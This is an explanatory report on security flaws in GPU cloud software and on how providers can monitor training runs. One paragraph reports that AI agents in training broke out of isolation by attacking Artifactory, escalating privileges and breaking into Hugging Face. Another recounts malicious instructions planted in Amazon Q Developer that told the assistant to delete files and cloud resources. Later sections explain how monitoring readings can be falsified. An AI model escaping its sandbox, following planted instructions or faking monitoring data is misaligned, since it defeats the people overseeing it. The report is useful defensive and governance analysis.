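Wiz's researchers reported a flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. NVIDIA published a bulletin in July that rated its severity 9.0. The privileged part of the toolkit accepted settings chosen by whoever built the container image, so a malicious image could make the toolkit run the attacker's code with administrator rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the flaw as a subtle configuration mistake. Exploiting it didn't require memory corruption, which many serious attacks depend on.

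The attacker gets root on the machine that runs the container. What they can do with it depends on who else uses the machine. A customer with a virtual machine to themselves would gain root only on their own guest, where they usually have it already. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) notes that an attacker must first be able to run code on the target system. That is a real obstacle on most machines, but some managed AI services run many customers' containers on the same machine, where anyone who opens an account can run code. Such an attacker could steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on that machine.

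An outsider could also publish a malicious image and wait for a customer to run it. A firewall that blocks incoming connections wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't require any. Wiz advised operators to begin with machines likely to run public or untrusted images.

Researchers had already used an earlier flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, against real services. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025), a talk by two Wiz researchers, describes an escape from a container at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. Wiz says that flaws of this kind gave its researchers access to sensitive customer data at DigitalOcean and at Replicate, a company that runs AI models for its customers. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2, but Wiz then found a bypass, CVE-2025-23359.

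These flaws affect so many companies because rival providers use the same toolkit. Suppose three providers each wrote their own, and each toolkit had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. The probability of all three having a flaw in the same year would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three providers used one toolkit with the same 5 per cent chance, the probability would be one in 20. A developer who divides work among several providers in case one has a security problem is therefore not protected from a flaw they all share.

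Sharing a toolkit has advantages. Researchers examine a program more closely when everyone uses it, and a single patch from NVIDIA fixes a flaw for every provider that installs it. Three separately built toolkits might each have had more flaws, and those might have been found later or not at all. But each provider has to install the patch, and attackers can use the same method against all those that haven't.

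Wiz estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments had the 2025 flaw, according to The Hacker News. Wiz sells a product that finds such flaws, and its figure doesn't show how many of these environments had several customers on one machine, where the flaw does most damage. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists no known exploitation.

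The fix came in toolkit version 1.17.8. Both AWS images compared earlier have newer versions, but some smaller providers were slow to update. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates compute providers, ran on 25 of them between April and July 2026. (Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs.) At several providers, a year after the fix, the testers could still break out of a container and become root on the virtual machine around it. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machine. The hypervisor would still have separated them from other customers, which is why Wiz recommends virtualisation or a similarly strong barrier wherever customers share hardware.

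At another provider, the testers did reach a second customer's machines, though that customer was a test account of their own. This provider ran several customers' workloads under shared Kubernetes control software, against the guidance for vCluster, the tool it used to do so. The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the NVIDIA program that installs the container toolkit on Kubernetes machines. In an afternoon, Nanos and colleagues built a demonstration in which one account ran commands on another's machines. A company that serves AI models to the public used the same cluster, and a real attacker might have been able to read its users' prompts and alter the answers they received. The provider fixed the problem, mostly by upgrading vCluster, after the testers had followed up for several months.

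The attacker may also be an AI system inside the customer's own training run. Nanos and colleagues describe agents that OpenAI was training in 2026 without internet access. The agents reached the internet by attacking Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages to isolated machines. They later used an already public flaw in the Linux kernel to gain higher privileges, and they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The agents exploited the kind of shared, privileged software that supplied stacks also contain, although OpenAI was using its own research systems and no provider's standard image was at fault.

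### A monitoring tool that outsiders could crash

DCGM Exporter, a companion to NVIDIA's DCGM, reads each GPU's temperature, power consumption, memory use, utilisation and errors, and publishes them over the network for a monitoring system to collect. Many operators use it with Prometheus, an open-source program that stores such measurements.

The exporter also had pages for developers to examine its own performance. Anyone who could connect to these pages could open them without logging in, and enough simultaneous requests would use up the exporter's memory. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, the security company Lava found this behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified official container, after first assuming that operators had left the pages open by mistake. NVIDIA published a bulletin on 28 July 2026 for the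 flaw, CVE-2026-47483, with a severity score of 8.2.

An attacker could use the flaw to crash the exporter, but not to run commands or steal a model. A crash would leave the operator without readings of GPU health and activity, and the extra load could also slow down a training job on the same machine. A provider that depended on the exporter to monitor its customers could no longer monitor a machine while training continued, and might mistake the crash for an ordinary fault. Customers with root could already stop the exporter, but the flaw let strangers stop it too.

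In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose exporters anyone on the internet could read. Together they reported over 12,000 GPUs, worth about $100 million by Lava's estimate, at nearly 300 organisations. Only about a quarter of the servers, roughly 500, also had the developer pages open, so outsiders could have crashed their monitoring. Lava's own counts leave out exporters on private networks, which an attacker could reach only after getting into the network some other way.

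The readings alone could help an attacker, since they included each GPU's exact model, its unique identifier and how busy it was. Lava also found 12,096 public servers running Node Exporter, a tool that reports on a server's operating system and hardware. Where a machine ran both tools, the researchers could match GPU activity to software versions and network equipment, and an attacker could then look up known flaws in those versions.

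The leaked readings also drew attention because of export controls. In October 2026 Lava reported that some of the monitoring exporters listed 32 NVIDIA B300 chips at internet addresses in China, where the United States restricts their sale. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports Lava's caution that the chips might be elsewhere, with traffic routed through China, and that the finding didn't establish a violation. NVIDIA didn't deny the findings but said smuggling was insignificant.

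Customers sometimes install the exporter themselves. Lava linked 71 of the servers with public DCGM exporters to Voltage Park, a company that rents out GPUs. Voltage Park confirmed that customers had deployed all of these exporters, and its security team contacted those customers. Lava's chief technology officer told Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* that providers are adding machines faster than they can secure them, while customers often don't know what they are inheriting or exposing. In Voltage Park's case, only the point about customers seems to apply to the DCGM exporters.

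NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 4.8.2. In current versions the developer pages are off by default, but operators still have to keep the ordinary readings away from the public internet themselves. In early August, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) listed no known exploitation.

### When the default setting is the problem

Installing a corrected version usually removes a flaw in code, but an unsafe default can survive many updates because the software is working as its makers intended and someone has to know which setting to change. The DCGM Exporter flaw was partly an unsafe default, since NVIDIA fixed it by turning off pages that had been on by default.

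AMD, which also makes GPUs, had a more serious case in May 2026. Its Device Metrics Exporter mainly takes measurements, much as DCGM Exporter does, but it accepted connections on any of the machine's network addresses. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that a remote attacker could use this to change the GPU's configuration and possibly put it out of service. The entry rates the severity at 9.2, on a newer version of the scale than NVIDIA used for DCGM Exporter.

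Trend Micro, a security company, found several organisations running NVIDIA's Riva, a framework for speech recognition and text-to-speech, in the cloud without authentication. Strangers could use the organisations' GPUs and abuse their access keys. Trend Micro attributed the exposure partly to misconfiguration and partly to two flaws in Riva. Anyone can connect to a rented machine with a public address, so missing authentication is likely to cause more trouble there than inside a company's data centre, where most people who can connect are colleagues.

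Some unsafe defaults weaken the provider's own controls. NVIDIA's BlueField is a network card that contains a small computer with its own operating system. Providers use it to keep customers' traffic apart and to run firewalls, because it can do this outside the server's operating system. In its default mode, however, the card trusts the server's administrator. NVIDIA also offers a "zero-trust" mode, which prevents that administrator from accessing the card's computer.

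A provider that relies on a BlueField card to control a bare-metal server's network can lose that control by leaving one setting unchanged. A customer who rents the server with root access is its administrator. If they take over the card, they could interfere with the rules that separate them from other customers. Their changes could remain after they leave, because wiping the server's disks doesn't erase software on the card. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this problem and found at least one server where the private connection to the card was open.

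Default settings also caused trouble in the network. Many GPU clusters use InfiniBand, a fast network that separates customers with numerical partition keys. One provider had given the testers their own key but left the default key active, and the testers could see 532 machine names and endpoints, some of them other customers'. At a second provider, the testers' four machines couldn't exchange test messages with one another, but they could find 80 machines on the network. The provider said it had prepared the cluster in a hurry and hadn't finished setting it up.

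Weak default passwords can expose a server's management controller. In May 2026, Lava counted 36,872 controller addresses on the public internet. According to BTW Media, two-thirds of them gave out information derived from a password before the visitor had logged in, a weakness known since 2013. Lava used this information to recover the factory-set passwords of two Supermicro servers at a GPU provider, but did not log in. The provider later fixed the problem. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* reports that Supermicro told the researchers it would review its default passwords for future hardware. An attacker who logged in to a controller would have the same power over the server as the provider, and nothing the customer installs in the operating system could reliably stop them.

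### Keys with too many permissions

Supplied software also needs permissions. A managed training service, for example, has to fetch the customer's data and container image and save checkpoints. It runs the job under an identity, an account for a program rather than a person. Broad permissions are a convenient default because they make the job unlikely to fail for lack of access. But any code in the job can use them, including a malicious package that the customer installed by accident.

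Nanos and colleagues found an identity with far too many permissions in a managed Slurm cluster. The provider gave each customer a dashboard with readings from their own machines, though the testers' dashboard also showed someone else's machine. The provider corrected the display, but the dashboard still used a key that could read every customer's measurements and logs. Anyone who used the key directly could bypass the display, which was all that separated one customer's data from another's.

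With this key, the testers could see how heavily other customers used their GPUs, the names of their projects and how much they stored in each directory. Those customers included banks, telecommunications companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The key didn't give access to training data or model weights, but a competitor could learn a good deal about a secret training run from project names and GPU use. The provider had collected this data to monitor its own cluster, and one badly chosen permission made it available to customers.

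Another provider had a key that gave it root access to every machine in the testers' cluster without a password. Such a key makes repairs easier, but an attacker who stole it would control all of those machines. Nanos and colleagues say that frontier AI companies rent bare-metal clusters for reasons like these and generally give the provider's staff read-only access to their systems.

This caution makes oversight through supplied software harder, because the companies with the largest training runs are also the most determined to keep a provider's privileged programs off their machines. A regulator could still require every provider to install the same monitoring agent. If the agent ran as root and accepted commands over the network, as OMI did in some configurations, one mistake in its code could expose every large training run at once. A program that had few privileges and only sent readings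 out would be safer, but its readings would be no harder to falsify.

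## Who patches the supplied software, and how can a customer check it?

A fix protects a machine only after someone installs it there, and on most rentals that is the customer's job. When a provider publishes a new standard image, new instances start with the corrected software, but an instance already running keeps its old software until someone updates or replaces it.

### Who is responsible for what

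AWS describes its own duty as security "of" the cloud and the customer's as security "in" the cloud. For an ordinary virtual machine, AWS looks after the building, hardware, network and hypervisor. The customer looks after the guest operating system and everything on it, including any software AWS put there. Microsoft divides the work on Azure virtual machines in much the same way. Responsibility depends on who controls a layer, not who wrote the software in it. Azure customers were therefore responsible for updating OMI, an agent many of them had never heard of.

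The container toolkit flaw of 2024 is a typical case. AWS published corrected images for its container services, and its *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2024-0133)* (2024) listed the services whose customers had to act. On its Kubernetes service, the machines in a customer's cluster kept the flawed toolkit until the customer upgraded or replaced them.

AWS promises more for its managed clusters. Its *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod AMI support policy* covers five components of the HyperPod images: the GPU driver, CUDA, the Linux kernel, the EFA software and the network plugin for NCCL. AWS supports each major version for 12 months and each minor version for six, and customers can turn on automatic patching. The policy doesn't cover the container toolkit, even though it had a critical flaw in 2025. AWS does update the toolkit on these images, but the policy doesn't require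 it to.

When support for an image ends, existing clusters can keep running it, but AWS won't create new clusters from it. The customer is then responsible for any vulnerabilities. With a custom image, the customer is responsible for "maintaining and patching all components" from the start. HyperPod customers have to build custom images on AWS's base image, so a customer who adds even one library also becomes responsible for patching everything in the base image.

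Even when the provider runs the machines, a fix may reach only newly started workloads. In November 2025, AWS responded to flaws in runc, a program that starts containers. AWS (2025) told customers who ran its container service on their own instances to move to new images or install the security updates themselves. On Fargate, where AWS manages the machines, it said tasks launched after a certain date would get the fix automatically. Tasks started earlier would have to be relaunched to get it.

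### Two fixes and the images that carried them

NVIDIA had published its bulletin on the 2025 toolkit flaw by 16 July, when the UAE Cyber Security Council circulated it. The next day, AWS released the corrected version, 1.17.8, as a package for its Amazon Linux 2023 operating system. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) gives a one-line command to install it, so a customer could fix a running machine almost immediately.

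The images are harder to trace. The earliest dated images that list version 1.17.8 are from 4 August, 18 days after the package, and appear in AWS's *Public AMI releases*, a page about HyperPod. An earlier image may also have had the fix. In its notes for the Amazon Linux 2023 base images, AWS recorded a new driver on 22 July and new EFA software on 8 August, but never mentioned the move to toolkit 1.17.8. A customer who relied on these notes couldn't tell which was the first safe image.

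Eighteen days is a long time to leave a critical flaw unpatched. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, gave its sites until the start of 24 July to install the fix, apply a workaround or remove the toolkit. In *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), EGI warned that it might suspend sites that failed to act. A site that waited for the 4 August images would have missed the deadline by 11 days.

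The GPU driver has a clearer record, but the images are easy to mix up. AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.7 (Amazon Linux 2023)* (2025), dated 27 September, lists driver 570.172.08. AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.6.0 (Ubuntu 22.04) 20251007* (2025) lists driver 580.95.05 and says it contains fixes from NVIDIA's October bulletin. The second image isn't an update of the first, because they belong to different product lines with different operating systems and PyTorch versions.

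A fair comparison requires two images from the same release line. AWS's *Deep Learning Base OSS Nvidia Driver GPU AMI (Ubuntu 22.04) 20250923* (2025) has the older driver, and AWS's *Deep Learning Base OSS Nvidia Driver GPU AMI (Ubuntu 22.04) 20251007* (2025), from two weeks later, has the newer one. AWS updated other lines at different times. On 26 September, it updated an Ubuntu 24.04 image for ARM processors to driver 580.82.07 but kept *Deep Learning Base OSS Nvidia Driver GPU AMI (Ubuntu 24.04) 20250926* (2025), for ordinary x86 processors, on the 570 series.

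| Product line | Date on the image (2025) | GPU driver |
|---|---|---|
| Base, Ubuntu 22.04 | 23 September | 570.172.08 |
| Base, Ubuntu 24.04, x86 | 26 September | 570.172.08 |
| Base, Ubuntu 24.04, ARM | 26 September | 580.82.07 |
| PyTorch 2.7, Amazon Linux 2023 | 27 September | 570.172.08 |
| Base, Ubuntu 22.04 | 7 October | 580.95.05 |
| PyTorch 2.6, Ubuntu 22.04 | 7 October | 580.95.05 |

The October images seem to be older than the bulletin they cite. GCVE's *Nvidia GPU Display Treiber* (2025) dates the bulletin to 8 October, and an unofficial copy, *Security Bulletin* (2025), dates it to 9 October. NVIDIA probably released the driver before it described the flaws. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA driver 580.95.05 released as the latest recommended for Linux* (2025) had reported the new version by 1 October, so AWS could have built images with it and mentioned the bulletin in the notes later.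 The date on an image may also differ from the day customers could first use it, and the web address of the notes for the PyTorch 2.6 image contains the date 14 October. The images therefore became available somewhere between two days before the bulletin and six days after it, which is quick in either case.

The update also moved these customers to a new driver series. NVIDIA had fixed the 570 series too, in version 570.195.03, according to heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*. AWS's HyperPod policy gives a move from 570 to 580 as an example of a change that customers should test with their own workloads. A month later, AWS had HyperPod images with each of the two fixed versions, though the 570 version came with Amazon Linux 2, which AWS was retiring.

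### The September 2026 bulletin

On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU driver and its virtual-GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 were in the driver, 63 rated high severity and 35 medium. The driver flaws affected the kernel-level parts and firmware of the Windows and Linux drivers, among others, and could let an attacker run code, gain privileges, read data or crash the machine. The virtual-GPU software had at least one critical flaw.

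That number is high for NVIDIA. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported 14 flaws in the May 2026 update, which also covered both products. One new driver can fix whichever of the 98 flaws affect a given machine. The work is installing that driver on every machine and checking that everything else still runs.

The provider and the customer each patch part of the software. Customers with root access install the driver in their own guests. The Virtual GPU Manager, part of the virtual-GPU software, runs on the host, where only the provider can replace it. The October 2025 bulletin included a flaw that could let a malicious guest attack this manager and possibly run code there. Other customers on the same server could only wait for the provider to fix it.

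The newest AWS images described so far date from August 2026. One of them, *Deep Learning Base OSS Nvidia Driver GPU AMI (Ubuntu 26.04) 20260807* (2026), has driver 595.91.07 and is 54 days older than the bulletin. It may still include the fixes, because NVIDIA sometimes releases a corrected driver before explaining what it corrects. To find out, the customer has to compare the driver number with the fixed versions in the bulletin.

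### Why long training runs put off updates

A driver has to be updated together with other software. In the PyTorch 2.6 image of 7 October 2025, AWS replaced Fabric Manager along with the driver, because the two have to match. Fabric Manager is the NVIDIA program that sets up the links between GPUs inside a server. AWS also installed a new Linux kernel and new kernel modules for Lustre, a file system that large clusters use. A customer who patches a machine by hand has to match the same components. Routine system updates don't do this, because AWS sets its images to skip the kernel packages.

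Security updates can also change how software behaves. When AWS moved its images to toolkit 1.17.4 in February 2025, the toolkit stopped making certain CUDA compatibility libraries available to containers by default. Teams that depended on these libraries had to change a search path to keep using them.

Updating the driver also means stopping any programs that are using the GPU, because Linux can't swap the driver's kernel module while they run. HyperPod's automatic patching is supposed to leave running workloads undisturbed, so a machine in the middle of a long job presumably keeps its old driver until the job stops. For a larger upgrade in July 2025, AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod AMI releases for Amazon EKS* warned that the cluster would be unavailable during the update. It advised customers to test on a smaller cluster first and restart training from a checkpoint afterwards.

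Little time is lost if all goes well. Suppose a run uses 16,000 GPUs for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour. An hour-long update takes up 16,000 GPU-hours, and redoing the work since the last checkpoint takes about 8,000 more. Together that is 0.07 per cent of the run's 34.6 million GPU-hours. Teams have more reason to fear a restart that fails, or one that succeeds on some machines and leaves the others with a different driver.

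They may also worry that an update will change the results of training. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A new version of cuBLAS or NCCL may add the same numbers in a different order, and over millions of steps the weights can diverge from those the old version would have produced. The new model is usually no worse, but if the loss rises a day after the update, engineers have another possible cause to rule out. A driver patch alone is less likely to change the results than a whole new image, which may also include new mathematical libraries.

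Waiting to patch can be reasonable. The worst flaw in the May 2026 bulletin, CVE-2026-24187, had a severity of 8.8, but an attacker needed to be able to run code on the machine already. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, the operator of some Dell servers at a financial firm asked whether patching was mandatory on a network with no outside connection. According to the post, Dell's support staff had sent the operator to NVIDIA, but the operator had no NVIDIA support licence. Even when a team has a cluster to itself, its code includes hundreds of packages written by strangers, and one malicious package is enough to let an attacker run code there.

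### What a customer can check

A customer checking a new instance for the 2025 toolkit flaw can start by comparing the image's identifier and owner account number with the ones AWS publishes. If both match, the instance started from AWS's image. The image's name is much weaker evidence, because anyone can publish an image with a similar name, and a script that picks the newest search result may launch someone else's image. Even a matching identifier shows only which image the instance started from, because set-up scripts may have changed the software since.

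The customer can also check which version of the toolkit is installed. Many vulnerability scanners only do this. Tenable's *Amazon Linux 2023 : nvidia-container, nvidia-container-toolkit (ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125)* (2025) warns that its scanner hasn't tested for the flaws and relies on the version number that the software reports. An intruder with root access could change that number. The installed version may also differ from the one in use. The toolkit runs each time a container starts, so an update applies to every container started afterwards, but a driver update takes effect only when someone reloads the driver or restarts the machine.

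Release notes are weaker evidence of what is installed than the machine itself. AWS recorded the upgrade from toolkit 1.17.3 to 1.17.4 twice, for images dated 31 January and 15 February 2025, so either one entry is wrong or the older version had come back in between. In August 2025, six days after announcing driver 570.172.08 for its HyperPod images, AWS listed a HyperPod image for ARM processors with 570.158.01, the version the new driver was meant to replace.

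A package signature shows that whoever holds a certain private key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. Linux distributions sign their packages, or the lists that contain the packages' checksums, and their installers normally check these signatures. By default, pip, the usual installer for Python packages, doesn't check who published a package.

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public Python index. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a package of the same name that the project kept on its own server, but pip gave the PyPI copy priority. People who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious copy. When a program loaded it, it sent the attacker SSH keys, the machine's list of user accounts and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory.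 The stable releases of PyTorch were not affected. A customer could have blocked the attack with a list of expected checksums, because the malicious file's checksum would not have matched.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, usually with their versions and sometimes with their checksums and origins. Its main use is to let a customer search for the machines that have a component after someone finds a flaw in it. A bill that gave only names might not have exposed the false torchtriton, which had the correct name. The list can also be incomplete; AWS's main list for the July 2026 image gives no CUDA version, although the image contains CUDA. It is also useful to record where each package came from. On 25 August 2025, AWS noted that four toolkit packages on its HyperPod images now came from a different repository. A customer who sees such a change without an explanation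 has good reason to ask about it.

Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a file. With such a record for torchtriton, an installer could have rejected the copy on PyPI because it didn't come from PyTorch's build system. But provenance doesn't help if an attacker changes the source code, as happened in July 2025 to Amazon Q Developer, an AI programming assistant that runs inside code editors. The attacker used an access token with too many permissions to add malicious instructions to the public source code of its Visual Studio Code extension, and AWS's normal release process packaged them in version 1.84. The instructions were for the assistant to delete files and cloud resources, though AWS said an error in the code kept them from running. Because the release did come from AWS, its signature and provenance record would both have passed a check,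 and only someone who read the change could have caught it.

A customer could in principle rebuild the software from source and compare the result with the supplied version. On a GPU machine this works only partly, because NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel module but not of the whole driver or the firmware. Customers can use all these checks to learn about their own machines, but proving to someone else what a machine has loaded requires signatures from the hardware.

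### Standard or minimal images

A customer can avoid some flaws by leaving software out of an image, which also leaves fewer packages to patch and fewer tools for an intruder to use. In February 2025, AWS dealt with flaws in two CUDA tools for inspecting compiled GPU code by removing the tools from its images. A training cluster could do without these tools, and without the text editor, boot-screen theme and Databricks kit on the July 2026 image. A cluster without a container toolkit or a provider agent would also have avoided the toolkit and OMI flaws.

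But every image must include the driver, in which NVIDIA found 98 flaws in September 2026. For driver flaws, updating an image quickly matters more than keeping it small, which gives standard images an advantage. AWS had already combined the October 2025 driver with a matching kernel and Fabric Manager. A team with a custom image has to do that work itself and repeat it for every bulletin. If only one engineer understands the image, the team may stop updating it when that engineer leaves.

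For most customers, a standard image that they replace regularly is probably safer. A frontier AI company can afford to build its own image and has stronger reasons to do so, because its model weights are worth stealing and it doesn't want the provider's privileged programs on the same machines. It can still start from the provider's base image, remove what it doesn't need, and automatically rebuild and test its image whenever the provider releases a new base. This keeps most of the benefit of the provider's testing. The company also has to schedule restarts, because machines in the middle of a run keep using the old image.

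## What can a provider observe about a training run?

A provider can learn a good deal about a training run without any software on the customer's machines. It knows how many GPUs the customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. It can also measure how much electricity the servers use and how much data crosses its switches. More detailed readings come from the GPUs, but on most large rentals the provider can get those only through software that the customer controls.

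Heim and colleagues list the facts a provider could observe. For each one, they assess whether providers already collect it and how a customer could alter it. The table arranges their assessments by where the provider would take each reading, starting with those furthest from the customer's code. "Inference" means running a finished model.

| Observable fact | Where the provider reads it | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer alter it? | What it reveals |
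|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, type and networking of machines requested | Rental records | Yes | Very difficult or impossible | What kind of work the customer probably plans |
| Hours of use | Billing records | Yes | Very difficult or impossible | A limit on how much computing the customer could have done |
| Power consumption | Server or GPU | Some do | Yes, with a substantial loss of efficiency | Roughly how hard the machines are working, and perhaps whether they are training or doing inference |
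| Traffic between servers | Network | Some do | Yes, perhaps with a substantial loss | Which machines work together and how they divide the work |
| Traffic between GPUs in one server | Inside the server | Some do | Yes, perhaps with a substantial loss | How the GPUs in a server divide the work |
| Use of GPU cores and memory bandwidth | GPU | Some do, but it is difficult on bare metal | Yes, perhaps with a substantial loss | Steady use suggests training, variable use suggests inference |
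| Operations in each number format | GPU counters | Rarely for individual customers, and difficult on bare metal | Yes, with a moderate loss | A direct measure of the arithmetic; low precision suggests AI |
| Changes to the weights in memory | GPU memory | No, not currently possible | Difficult | Whether the model is learning |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | Customer's code | No, it needs the customer's consent | Unclear | How the customer trains the model |
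| Training data | Customer's files | No, it needs the customer's consent | Unclear | What the model learns from |

The efficiency losses in the fourth column apply to a customer who disguises training by changing the workload, for instance by running the GPUs more slowly. On a cluster that costs millions of dollars, these losses may be a deterrent. But they don't deter a customer who controls the software that reports a reading, because that customer can falsify the reading and train at full speed.

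Heim and colleagues based their account of what providers collect partly on interviews with six large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024. These providers said they often recorded how customers' clusters and machines behaved, and used the data to improve their services. A more recent example is the managed cluster whose dashboard key exposed every customer's GPU use to SemiAnalysis's testers in 2026. Six interviews are too few to establish how common such recording is across the industry, and no major provider publishes exactly how it measures customers' use for billing. The account is also out of date in one respect, because separate readings for each number format were unusual in 2024, but NVIDIA's own monitoring agent now collects them by default on any machine where someone installs it.

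### Billing, power and network traffic

Providers bill for on-demand machines in units ranging from a second to an hour, and for reserved ones by the day or month, so they have a precise record of what each account rented. They know less about who is behind the account, because customers can falsify much of the identifying information that providers collect, such as names, billing addresses and device details.

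A provider can get some idea of what a customer intends from the order. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a customer who asks for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. The provider also knows how it has connected the machines, so it can rule out a parallel job across machines that can't communicate.

A provider can tell whether the machines are working by measuring their power use and network traffic. It can take these measurements out of band, meaning outside the customer's operating system, for example at a server's power supply or at a network switch. On many servers, the management controller can also read each GPU's temperature and power through its own connection to the board. None of these measurements rely on the customer's GPU driver, so replacing the driver doesn't change them.

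A server draws far more power when its GPUs are busy than when they are idle. But power doesn't rise linearly with the rate of operations, so a provider estimating operations from power has to calibrate for each type of machine. Moving data also uses energy, which a power meter can't distinguish from the energy used for arithmetic.

The provider's switches can record how much data each machine sends, where it goes and when. The exchange of gradients at every training step produces a repeating pattern of traffic, which varies with how the model is divided. Encryption would hide the gradients but not the volume or timing of the traffic. Traffic between GPUs inside one server never reaches the provider's switches.

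Data entering or leaving the cluster is also informative, and many providers already meter it for billing. A large training run usually exchanges little data with the internet while it is under way, whereas a model serving the public constantly receives requests and returns answers. Steady traffic to another data centre could mean machines there are taking part in the run.

### NVML and DCGM

The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) is a programming interface that comes with the GPU driver. Monitoring programs use it to get readings from the driver, such as a GPU's power consumption. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training from nine NVML readings taken once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, the speeds of the core and memory clocks, and the traffic in each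 direction between the GPU and the rest of the server.

NVML provides these readings on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016, and according to Rahman and Tajdari, collecting them doesn't measurably slow down the work. More detailed measurements can slow it greatly. In another monitoring proposal that they cite, Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for examining individual compute kernels, added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to running time. A one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, so no provider could leave the tool on during a customer's training run.

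NVML's main utilisation figure is the share of time in which the GPU was running any compute kernel, so a program that uses only a small part of the chip can show 100 per cent. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), NVIDIA's tool for monitoring many GPUs, has more informative measures. One is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, were active. Others cover activity in particular number formats, how busy the GPU's memory was, and how many bytes the GPU exchanged with other GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. A provider could use these measures to estimate how much arithmetic a run had done and make a reasonable guess at how the customer had divided the model across GPUs.

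DCGM also reports each GPU's total energy use, which NVIDIA describes as the energy used since the driver was last reloaded. This total would be convenient for a provider that checks only occasionally, but anyone who can reload the driver can reset it to zero.

### Who can read the GPU?

On bare metal, the driver is in the customer's operating system, so the provider can use NVML or DCGM only if the customer agrees to run a program that reports back.

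Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could measure a machine's activity from a hypervisor or other privileged software, but a hypervisor helps less on large GPU instances, where the provider usually passes each GPU through to the customer's virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Using GPU Pass-Through* explains that the driver in that virtual machine then has exclusive access to the GPU, so the host has no driver that NVML could query. The provider also can't briefly take the GPU back to check on it, because a GPU can't be in pass-through mode and shared mode at the same time, and some hypervisors need a restart of the whole server to switch.

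The provider can see more when several virtual machines share a GPU, because NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager then stays on the host, under the provider's control. Customers with smaller jobs rent GPUs this way, but a large training run uses whole GPUs.

In a managed training service, the provider runs the driver, so it can read NVML and DCGM directly. These readings are reliable as long as the customer's code stays inside its container. A customer who escaped through a flaw like the one in NVIDIA's container toolkit could gain root access and falsify the readings. Readings from managed clusters are less reliable because the customer has root access from the start.

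With a training API such as Tinker, the provider also receives the information in the last two rows of the table, because its servers run the training steps. Heim and colleagues point out that on ordinary rentals, providers promise not to look at customers' code and data unless keeping the cluster healthy or complying with the law requires it. Some customers may be able to use confidential computing to prove particular facts about a run without showing the provider anything else.

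A customer with root access has several ways to falsify GPU readings. They could replace the NVML library with a version that returns invented numbers, or modify NVIDIA's kernel module, whose source code is public. They could also interfere with the connection between two programs without changing NVIDIA's software. For instance, NVIDIA's monitoring agent takes its readings from a DCGM service whose address the machine's administrator can set, so the customer could direct the agent to a program that imitates DCGM.

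Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody falsifies the NVML readings. They assume that a customer who rents GPUs from a cloud provider controls ordinary programs but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. That fits a managed training service, but on bare metal or with pass-through, the customer controls the operating system that contains the driver and can therefore falsify the readings. For a company that owns its hardware and wants to deceive a regulator, the paper requires protection in the chip itself to prevent the company from disabling the readings, changing them or sending false ones.

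A provider can detect some false reports from a guest by comparing them with out-of-band readings. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power readings for 49 workloads on one desktop computer against a smart plug at the wall. A provider could make the same comparison at each server's power supply. Eight H100 GPUs (NVIDIA's main data-centre chip of 2022 to 2024) with a limit of 700 watts each can together draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. If the guest reports that all eight are idle while the server draws 9 kilowatts, the report conflicts with the measured power. A customer who reports the right power but the wrong tensor-core activity would be harder to catch.

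### How much computing did the customer use?

Compute accounting means estimating how many arithmetic operations a workload has used. It matters to regulators because some rules apply only above a fixed number of operations. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations.

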